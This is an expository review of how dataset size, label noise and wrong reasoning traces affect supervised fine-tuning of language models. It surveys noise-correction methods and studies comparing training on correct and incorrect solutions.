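The newest evidence favours larger datasets. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions and training rewards the correct answers. Researchers have often found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves reasoning in other subjects more than SFT does. Hou and colleagues point out that these comparisons usually give SFT one solution per question and reinforcement learning eight attempts. They increased the SFT set from about 10,000 solutions to 39,000 and then 138,000, and most of the solutions added in the last step had wrong answers.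 Performance on 12 tests outside mathematics rose with each increase, until SFT matched reinforcement learning.

The additional examples were new solutions to old questions, so this experiment falls between repeating data and adding fresh data. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used rare methods more often on the other tests. Hou and colleagues also prove, for a shallow transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models), that SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning when its examples cover too few methods, and can catch up when they cover more. Unlike the linear theory, this result accounts for variety, which a single dividing line can't represent.

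Some of the improvement from larger training sets may again come from models learning to answer in the expected form rather than reasoning better. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. Yet four of the seven models that Hou and colleagues trained on one solution per question scored below 4%, so the scoring must have missed many of their answers.

Dropping data still helped in one of their comparisons. Training on about 15,000 questions, with one solution each, gave worse results outside mathematics than training on a set of about 10,000 that excluded questions the model had never solved during reinforcement learning. LIMO and s1 removed questions that were too easy, whereas this comparison removed ones that were too hard. Both choices could help if the most useful questions are those the model can only just solve.

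The evidence is still unsettled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), concludes that quantity matters less than quality and structure, despite results such as those from Sun and colleagues' runs. It also warns that many findings in this area are correlations. Longer traces, for example, may come with harder problems, a different teacher and more training tokens, any of which could explain a better score.

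Yu and colleagues also review several studies that found an early SFT checkpoint to be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a later one with higher scores. Reinforcement learning depends on the model trying different ways of solving a problem, and heavy repetition during SFT makes it less likely to do so. The number of epochs that gives the best model after SFT may therefore be too many if reinforcement learning follows, as it usually does for reasoning models.

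## How much damage do wrong labels do?

The s1 model did well even though a grader judged only about half of the solutions in its training set correct. A long solution can contain many good steps before a wrong answer, but a model can learn only the error from a wrong one-word label. The damage from wrong one-word labels depends on how many there are and on whether the errors form a pattern.

Suppose people are labelling restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Occasional slips of the hand cause random errors, which are equally likely on every review. Someone who misreads the instructions and marks every three-star review as positive makes systematic errors. Many real errors depend only partly on the input. Sarcastic reviews, for instance, get wrong labels more often than plain ones, but not always.

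### What a noisy example is worth

For random errors in a two-class task, a short calculation gives the cost. Take a candidate rule for classifying reviews that is wrong on a fraction $R$ of them, and let each label flip with probability $e$. The rule disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is intact, or when the rule is right and the label has flipped. The total rate of disagreement is

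$$R(1-e) + (1-R)e = e + (1-2e)R$$

If $e$ is below one half, a better rule still disagrees with the labels less often than a worse one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason why choosing the rule that best fits the noisy data still works. But the gap between any two rules shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many. Turned round, $n$ noisy examples carry about as much signal as

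$$n(1-2e)^2$$

clean ones. At 20% noise, 10,000 examples are worth 3,600 clean ones, and at 40% they are worth only 400.

This rule of thumb assumes a weak signal, meaning that even clean labels follow the true pattern only a little more often than chance. If clean labels are highly predictable, each one is very informative and flips do more damage. For example, when 95% of clean labels follow the pattern, a label with a 20% chance of having been flipped is worth about 10% of a clean one rather than 36%. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$ for any learning algorithm, including one running on a quantum computer.

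The formula also shows how much a filter can help, because $n(1-2e)^2 = (R-W)^2/(R+W)$, where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong labels. For example, a filter might keep 90% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones.

| Noise in 10,000 examples | Worth, unfiltered | Right and wrong labels kept | Worth, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,220 | 8,820 and 40 | 8,700 |
| 5% | 8,100 | 8,550 and 100 | 8,250 |
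| 20% | 3,600 | 7,200 and 400 | 6,080 |
| 40% | 400 | 5,400 and 800 | 3,410 |

At 40% noise, the filter makes the data more than eight times as valuable. Below about 4%, it does harm, because losing the correct examples it discards hurts more than removing the errors helps. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the noise rate before deciding whether to filter.

### Checking the rule against a real model

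In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They first trained it on clean sets of different sizes. Then they added errors to the full set of 2,818 examples and looked up how many clean examples gave the same accuracy.

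With 20% random errors, the full set was worth about 1,098 clean examples, or 0.39 clean examples per noisy one, and half the set was worth 0.34 per noisy one. Both ratios are close to the formula's 0.36, though this is partly luck, since the formula is for tasks with two options and these have up to 12. At 40% noise, the set should be worth about 110 clean examples by the formula, but the model reached 78.1% accuracy, the same as a model trained on roughly 440.

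Random wrong labels do less damage when there are more options, because the errors are spread among them and the right label stays the most common at higher noise rates. For $K$ equally likely options and a noise rate of $e$, the same weak-signal argument gives a factor of $\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right)^2$. At 40% noise, the factor is 0.04 with two options, 0.16 with three and 0.32 with twelve.

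Wrong labels can do more damage when they consistently favour the same wrong option than when they are scattered at random. When Khan and Misri changed each wrong label to the option that the model already confused most with the right one, 20% noise lowered accuracy by 7.4 points instead of 3.4, and the set was only as useful as 455 clean examples. Each figure comes from a single run. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar gap at 30% noise, a loss of 7.0 points for confusable errors and 3.9 for random ones, though apparently with labelled examples placed in the model's prompt instead of used for training.

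Real errors seem to involve confusable options more often than random errors would. A language model wrote all of Khan and Misri's labels, and a second model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of those in the test set. In 16 of 33 disagreements about which option to choose, the second model picked the most confusable alternative, compared with about nine expected if it had chosen among the wrong options at random.

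### Why the rule fails for systematic errors

Suppose 2% of the 10,000 reviews have three stars, and all of those have the wrong label. The formula still gives the set a value of 9,220 clean examples. But a classifier that copies the annotators' mistake matches every label, while a perfect classifier disagrees with 2% of them. Training therefore teaches the mistake, and ten times as many reviews from the same annotators would only reinforce it.

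The damage depends on the error rate for each kind of input, not on the average. If 30% of sarcastic reviews are mislabeled, most of their labels are still right, and the model can learn the correct pattern from enough data. If 60% are mislabeled, the model will learn to misread sarcasm, however low the overall error rate is.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found the same contrast in small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give each solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in this test, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%. When all the errors followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending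 on model size, and nearly 50% once Krestnikov adjusted for the false solutions being slightly shorter. A consistent error does not always remove the preference for the correct solution, however. With a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication, the correct solution still got 55.6%.

### Flipped labels and misspelt prompts

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks and compares wrong labels with errors in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) to judge the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage and translate English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. In some runs, they "flipped" labels by replacing the correct response with the opposite sentiment, an answer taken from another question or an unrelated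 French sentence. In separate runs, they kept the original responses and added typing or grammar errors to the prompts.

The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, F1 (overlap with the correct answer) for questions and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

| Task and model | Clean | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% typing errors | 40% grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
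| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
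| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Flipped labels did by far the most harm. With 40% of labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94.4 to 57.7, below the 70.0 it scored before any fine-tuning. Typing errors in the prompts made little difference, which makes sense because the loss covers only the response and a reader can still understand "the fodo was terrible". The typing errors were also less severe, since they affected about one word in ten of the prompt, while a flip replaces the whole target.

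Several scores don't fall steadily as noise increases. Llama 2 did better on sentiment with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and its score on questions fell to 52.2 at 30% and then rose to 73.9 at 40%. A rate of 30% did more damage than 40% in three of the nine rows, although the paper describes 40% as the most damaging rate for every model and task. GPT-2 scored 44.0 after training on misspelt passages, well above its score after training on clean ones, which is just as odd.

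Random variation between runs explains at least some of this. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, Llama 2 scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 in three further runs that differed only in their random seed. The first score shows no damage, and the last is far below chance. The flips may not all have been random, either. According to an appendix, GPT-2 scored 75.5 at 40% noise when the experimenters used influence scores to choose which labels to flip, and 82.3 when they chose at random. The main table lists 75.5, so its numbers may overstate the harm from random flips.

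Wrong labels can do more damage to a stronger model. In *RobustFT*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for individual benchmarks with 30% of the training responses wrong, and it scored lower than before fine-tuning on four of five benchmarks. On MMLU it fell from 65.3 to 59.5, and with 70% noise to 37.3. The weaker Llama 3.2 3B improved on four of the five at 30% noise, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. Labels that are mostly right can still help a model that gets most answers wrong, and the 3B model gained most on classifying the sentiment of financial news, where it rose from 39.9 to 56.2.

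### Clean patterns first, errors later

Models often fit the correct examples before they fit the errors. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, and tracked the first digit of the model's answers. By step 4,000, the model was giving the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen their correct answers. It started to reproduce the wrong labels only after step 5,000. By the end, it had memorised them and could still add unseen numbers almost perfectly.

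The gradient explains this order. Correct sums all follow the same rule, so their updates reinforce one another, while random errors push in different directions and largely cancel. Once the model has learned the rule, however, the correct examples contribute little to the gradient. Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.99 in each of 95 correct examples and 0.01 in each of 5 wrong ones. The gradient on the target's logit then has a size of 0.01 for each correct example and 0.99 for each wrong one, for totals of 0.95 and 4.95. The errors now supply 84% of the combined total, so with further training the model mostly memorises them.

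*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. When half of the labels were wrong, accuracy on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems rose together at first and then diverged.

Models don't always learn in this order. In another arithmetic experiment, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models memorised wrong labels faster than right ones, and learned to solve new problems only much later. Systematic errors should also be an exception, because their gradients reinforce one another as those of correct examples do. Du and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation collapses if the noise is high enough.

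Pretraining gives a model some protection against wrong labels. In tests on images, *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found that pretrained models lost accuracy more slowly than models trained from scratch as annotators made more errors. LoRA might also help because it trains fewer weights and so has less capacity to memorise errors, but the evidence is mixed. Earlier work reviewed in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning, while in the paper's own comparison at 40% noise, GPT-2 scored 73.9 with LoRA and 75.5 without it.

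### Stopping early and dropping high-loss examples

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model starts to memorise the wrong labels. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained a 250-million-parameter model on science questions with many wrong labels, and its accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.1% as training went on. Stopping early would have avoided this drop. But the developer needs some trustworthy labels to see when accuracy peaks, and early stopping can't help if the model learns the errors first. It can also hurt on clean data. With Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning traces, a developer who watched the loss on unseen examples would have stopped too soon.

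Small-loss selection uses the same early phase to find labelling errors. After brief training, the developer drops the examples with a high loss because they are likely to be mislabelled. The review in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes such methods as effective for classifying images. Dohmatob and colleagues' rule of keeping easy examples is similar.

This is the opposite of selecting for difficulty. It drops the obscure poet's correct birthplace along with the wrong answer "Lyon", and it keeps any wrong answer to which the model already assigns high probability. Yang and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning for reasoning, examples with a low loss aren't necessarily useful.

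### Correcting the loss

Loss correction keeps every example but builds the noise into the model's predictions. If labels flip at rate $e$ and the model gives a label probability $p$ of being true, the probability of seeing that label in the data is

$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$$

Training then minimises $-\ln q$ instead of $-\ln p$. Suppose $e$ is 0.2 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.01. Then $q$ is 0.206, and the loss is 1.6 instead of 4.6. The gradient on the label's logit shrinks from 0.99 to about 0.03, so a wrong label has hardly any effect if the model gives it a very low probability. The same is true of a correct label, at least until similar examples have raised its probability.

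The method needs the noise rate or, with several classes, a table of how often each label turns into each of the others. Diochnos explains that when labels flip at random, a developer can estimate an upper bound on the rate from the noisy data itself. For errors with more structure, the developer usually needs some clean labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tests a related method that adjusts the loss separately for different kinds of mistake. This approach raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on four datasets for finding names in text. It worked best when the adjustment matched the errors of the model that had written the labels, and measuring those errors took a small set of clean labels.

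Open-ended responses are another obstacle. A table of label changes makes sense for reviews labeled positive or negative, but a free-form question has no finite list of possible wrong answers.

### Relabelling

Replacing a bad label can be better than dropping the example. At 20% noise, the filter described earlier rejects 2,400 of the 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 are mislabelled. If the developer relabels those 2,400 with 80% accuracy and keeps them, the set is worth about 6,790 clean examples, compared with 6,080 if they are dropped. By the same formula, relabelling is better than dropping only if more than about 71% of the new labels are correct.

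Luo and colleagues have the model itself relabel the examples. It answers each training question once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. If both answers agree with the given label, the example counts as clean. Otherwise, the model answers again with a few similar clean examples in its prompt, and a review step combines this answer with the reasoned one to make a new label. The method keeps the half of the relabelled examples with the highest confidence and fine-tunes on them together with the clean ones.

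With 30%, 50% and 70% noise, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.2, 68.0 and 67.6 on MMLU when trained with Luo and colleagues' method, compared with 59.5, 47.5 and 37.3 after plain fine-tuning. The model scored 65.3 without fine-tuning, so most of the method's advantage comes from avoiding damage. Luo and colleagues don't report a result for fine-tuning on fully correct labels, so it is unclear how much of the loss their method recovers.

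This kind of relabelling depends on the model knowing the answer. A model that doesn't know the poet's birthplace would probably disagree with the correct label and might replace it with a guess. If the model is already good at the task, the given labels may add nothing. On the financial-news task, training only on the model's own answers scored 82.8, while the full method scored 80.5 at 50% noise and 76.2 at 70%.

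In reinforcement learning, the model's answers improve during training, so labels can be replaced as it learns. Yang and colleagues replace a label with the model's most common answer once that answer has stayed the same over time and is becoming more frequent. With half of the labels wrong, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics tests from 36.1 to 44.9, about what it scored with 10% of labels wrong. The wrong labels were strings that the model was unlikely to produce itself. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that the model initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong label, so the method could fail when the wrong label is a popular misconception.

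### Modelling the annotators

If several people labelled the data and the developer knows who labelled what, the noise rate can differ from person to person. Ghiasvand and colleagues give each annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, and treat a label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess among the $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label} = y) = \beta_i\, p(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

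Training adjusts each annotator's reliability $\beta_i$ along with the model's weights, without using labels known to be correct. An annotator whose labels rarely fit the pattern in everyone else's gets a low $\beta_i$, so their labels have little effect.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real labels from crowd workers. On the task of detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, with one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the three datasets with annotators of mixed quality, REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. These conditions favored REALM because the researchers had kept only the most and least accurate annotators. On a fourth dataset, whose trained annotators were all about equally good, REALM made no difference.

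One experiment simulated three annotators answering two-choice questions about everyday physics. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. When the error rate $e$ exceeds one half, the factor $1-2e$ is negative, so the worse rule fits the labels better. The largest model, with 780 million parameters, learned to give the wrong answer and scored 26%. With REALM it scored 76%, almost as high as the 78% from fully correct labels.

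The reliability estimates are also least accurate on two-choice tasks. In that experiment, the good annotator's estimated reliability was 0.28 with the 250-million-parameter model, although the estimates still put the three annotators in the right order. The tests of systematic errors on the same questions are hard to trust. With two choices, each question has only one possible wrong label, so random and systematic errors should have the same effect, yet ordinary fine-tuning scored 26% with random errors and 76% with systematic ones. The systematic version probably contained far fewer errors than intended. On the other four datasets, REALM's average advantage for the largest model fell from 9.0 points with random errors to 5.4 with systematic ones. Each simulated annotator there made a different systematic error. If they had all made the same one, their labels would have agreed, and REALM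 could not have detected the errors.

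## Can a wrong solution still teach a model to reason?

Developers who collect reasoning traces from another model (the teacher) usually throw away every trace with a wrong final answer and train their own model (the student) on the rest. Several groups have tested whether this filtering helps.

### Wrong content and broken structure

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. (This is not the Li who introduced IFD.) They also trained it on damaged versions of those traces, and on the same number of traces with wrong final answers. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

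| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Random digits in 70% of places | 62.0 |
| Random digits throughout | 2.7 |
| Steps in random order | 56.1 |
| No steps, only the final write-up | 49.5 |
| Steps from other correct traces | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong answers produced about three quarters of the improvement that training on correct ones did. The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the original model, but the model's four scores average 54.2.

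The digits show why random errors in a trace can be fairly harmless. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are unchanged and a tenth of the replacements are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The right digit therefore remains the best guess, as the right label does when random errors are spread over many options. When every digit is random, the right one is no more common than any other, and the model learns to write nonsense.

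Disrupting the order of the steps did much more harm. In the last row of the table, every step came from a correct solution, but to a different problem, and the student scored well below the original model. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of the student's responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student apparently learns how one step follows from another, and a solution with a wrong final answer keeps most of those connections intact.

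Filtering traces by how they proceed may therefore be more useful than filtering them by their answers. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that dropping the 10% of DeepSeek-R1 traces that most often branched off into new approaches raised average accuracy by 1.5% for one model and 3.0% for another. A comparison that dropped the longest traces instead showed that length did not explain the gain.

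### Correct and wrong traces from different problems

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained three student models on reasoning traces from smaller, weaker models and averaged their scores on five math and science tests.

| Student and teacher | Before training | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
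| 14B student, 7B teacher | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B student, 14B teacher | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

(The paper's text gives 53.5 for the 14B student with correct traces, but the scores in its table average 53.2.) Wrong traces alone raised the average by 13 to 17 points. Some of that gain must come from learning to answer in the expected form, because the 7B student originally scored 14% on the four-option GPQA questions, where guessing would give 25%.

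Every student still did best when trained on only the correct traces, even compared with training on the full set, which contained the same correct traces plus the wrong ones. But each teacher wrote only one trace per problem, so the correct and wrong sets had no problems in common. The wrong set probably contained harder problems, and the two sets probably differed in size.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on wrong traces worked slightly better than training on correct ones when the number of examples and updates was equal. They trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 traces from Qwen3-8B. With wrong traces, the model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% with correct ones. On AIME 2025, it scored 0.9 points higher with correct traces. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces may have helped because they came from harder problems.

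Fan and colleagues report a larger advantage from keeping wrong traces. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write new traces for the 1,000 s1 questions and shortened many of them. The same model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 when trained on all 1,000 traces and 43.3% when trained on only the 421 correct ones. On HMMT 2025, another competition with 30 questions, it scored 53.3% and 33.3%.

This is weak evidence. The filtered set is less than half the size, and the gap on AIME is two questions. The model scored 73.3% on AIME before training, so both sets lowered its score. Every score also matches a whole number of questions out of 30, which suggests one attempt per question. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts, the model trained on all the traces scores 32.7% on HMMT, about the same as the filtered set's 33.3%.

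### Correct and wrong traces for the same problems

To separate correctness from difficulty, an experimenter needs a correct and a wrong trace for each problem. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write 64 solutions to each of the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, and kept one correct and one wrong solution per problem where they could. This gave 5,809 correct traces and 6,076 wrong ones, so at least 4,385 problems appear in both sets.

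Gemma 2 2B solved 23% of the test problems after training on correct traces and 19% after training on wrong ones. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 34% and 32%. Llama 3.1 8B did about the same in both cases, with 22% and 23%.

In all three cases, training on wrong traces gave accuracy 2 to 4 points higher than training on the correct human-written solutions that come with the dataset. But Chandra and colleagues report the best accuracy reached in each set-up, which favours erratic results. Llama's average accuracy was lower with wrong traces (15%) than with human solutions (17%).

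Correctness mattered far more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. Gemma 2 2B solved 36% of puzzles after training on correct traces and 16% after training on the same number of wrong ones, and the other two models had similar gaps. A wrong Countdown trace is a search that never found a solution, so it gives the model no example of a successful search.

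Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, used much larger sets. (This is not the Yu who led the survey of SFT for reasoning.) They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. The two sets draw on the same problems in different proportions, because a problem that the teacher solved 15 times out of 16 contributes 15 correct traces and one wrong one.

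The comparisons differ in what they hold constant. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Same number of examples? | Same problems? | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, four mathematics tests | Yes | No | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 14B student | Probably not | No | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Yes | No | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| Fan and colleagues, AIME 2025 | No (421 and 1,000) | No | 43.3 | 50.0 (all traces) |
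| Chandra and colleagues, MATH, Gemma 2 2B | Nearly | Mostly | 23 | 19 |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown, Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Mostly | 36 | 16 |

No experiment with naturally wrong traces holds both dataset size and problem difficulty exactly constant. In the two rows that come closest, correct traces give better results. In the rows that favour keeping wrong traces, the set that includes them can have harder problems, more examples or both.

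### Most of the steps are right

Wrong traces most likely help because most of their content is correct. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. Only 45% of solutions will be free of errors. The other 55% will contain 1.4 wrong steps on average, so about 96% of their steps will be right. A filter on the final answer could discard more than half of the traces, although only 2% of all steps are wrong.

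The filter also lets some bad reasoning through. In one example from Chandra and colleagues, the problem is to count the ways of choosing four courses from six under certain conditions. One trace counts the same cases twice but gets the right answer, 9, by luck. Another divides the problem into the right cases but miscounts two of them and gets 15. The filter would keep the first and discard the second, which has the better method. Chandra and colleagues also checked by hand ten Gemma traces with correct answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of the traces with correct answers had flawed reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems.

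They also tested this explanation by making the errors worse. They asked Gemma 2 27B for solutions with thoroughly bad reasoning and mixed these with correct traces. One of the bad solutions, to a simple question about lemonade, multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons.

| Share of deliberately flawed traces | Gemma 2 2B accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
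| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training only on bad reasoning lowered the score below the untrained model's 12%, whereas training on naturally wrong traces had raised it to 19%.

Wrong traces may also teach a general way of working rather than facts about particular problems. Yu and colleagues tested student models on the same problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13% of them before training, 35% after training on wrong solutions, and 36% after training on correct ones. The students hadn't simply memorised the wrong answers. Each problem had nearly nine wrong traces on average, so their answers probably disagreed, which would have made any single answer harder to learn.

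### What a filter on answers removes

Filtering also makes the training set smaller and easier, since hard problems have fewer correct traces. In Fan and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens for all 1,000 traces and 8,300 for the correct ones, so the filter had removed many of the longest attempts.

Losing examples matters most when there are few to begin with. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces, and it averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding 2,560 wrong traces raised the average to 26.4%, though the model also received six times as many updates on the larger set, because both runs lasted 15 epochs. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

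Hou and colleagues trained on a large set of solutions, most of which had wrong answers, although a grading model judged most of the intermediate steps correct. Training on this set, their largest, gave an average of 43.7 on general reasoning tests. When they raised the share of correct solutions and kept the total the same, the average was 43.4. The number of solutions seems to have mattered more than whether their answers were correct.

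*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that wrong mathematics traces improved reasoning in other subjects more than correct ones did. This could also be because the wrong traces came from harder problems. A developer with enough compute can keep sampling solutions to the hard problems until some are correct. Otherwise, it makes sense to keep wrong traces for problems that would disappear from the set without them.

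### Responses that fit the model

Response fit, or how probable a response already is under the student model, could explain why wrong machine-written traces beat correct human ones. At the start of training, Gemma 2 2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on everything Gemma 2 27B generated. But good fit is not enough, because the deliberately flawed traces fit as well as the correct ones and still did harm.

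Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested fit while keeping the questions fixed. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each prompt $x$ from different models or datasets. It then keeps the response that the student finds most probable before training:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in R(x)} p(y \mid x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of candidate responses. This takes one forward pass per candidate and no gradients.

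Zhang and colleagues applied the method to about 350,000 prompts, with 1.03 million responses in total, from the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They averaged six scores covering chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Student | Least probable response | Random response | Most probable response | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 34.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
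| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 44.8 |

The first three columns use the same prompts and the same number of examples, so this comparison is much better controlled than most tests of selection. Training on the most probable response beat training on a random one by 2.4 to 3.9 points, and also beat training on all the responses.

Length may explain part of the gain. The formula uses the probability of the whole response, which every extra token lowers. A 100-token response with an average token probability of 0.8 would therefore score higher than a 300-token response with an average of 0.9.

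GRAPE also outperformed training only on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues on code and reasoning, with responses filtered for correct answers, GRAPE scored 2.7 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B as the student and 13.8 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B.

Choosing probable responses is compatible with the advice to train on hard examples, because a developer can choose hard questions and then, for each one, the correct answer closest to how the student already writes.

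### Training a model on its own words

The model's own responses fit it best, but training on them alone teaches it nothing new. In a large sample, each answer appears about as often as the model already predicts, so the updates cancel on average, as they did with nine "Paris" answers and one "Lyon".

Keeping only the solutions with correct answers breaks this balance. Chandra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,497 of its own correct solutions, and it reached 23% on MATH, compared with 20% after training on its own wrong solutions and 19% after training on human ones. Gemma 2 2B produced only 1,295 correct solutions. Training on those brought it to 19%, compared with 17% from 7,500 human solutions and 23% from correct solutions by a larger model in the same family.

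Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's solutions can score lower than the model that wrote them. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on solutions from Llama 3.1 70B, and it scored 18.2% on MATH. They then trained a fresh copy of Mistral on solutions written by this fine-tuned model, and the copy scored only 15.9%. Scores also fell in three similar experiments, by 1.7 to 6.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to a lack of variety in the solutions, but the first Mistral model solved fewer than one in five test problems, so it may also have passed on many errors.

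Rewriting is a compromise that keeps the content of a trusted response but uses a model's wording. Ideally, the student does the rewriting. Chandra and colleagues tested a closely related method, in which they had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human MATH solutions while preserving correctness and adding no new details. The paraphrases raised Gemma 2 2B from 17% to 20% and Gemma 2 9B from 30% to 37%, which was the larger student's best result with any training set. On short Python problems, paraphrases raised three students by 5, 6 and 18 points.

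Better fit may not be the main reason paraphrasing helps. It lowered the perplexity of the MATH solutions only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase also ends with the "Final Answer" line specified in their prompt, while the human solution does not, so some of the gain could come from learning to present the answer in the expected format. Developers should also check rewrites against the originals, because a model that misinterprets a solution can introduce an error while making it sound more natural.

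### Where wrong responses remain harmful

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and science questions with checkable answers, and from student models that could already do much of the work. Pretraining and thousands of other calculations can counteract a trace that contains 7 × 8 = 54, but there may be nothing to contradict a response that gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure poet. In a short answer, the error may also be all that the student is trained to produce.

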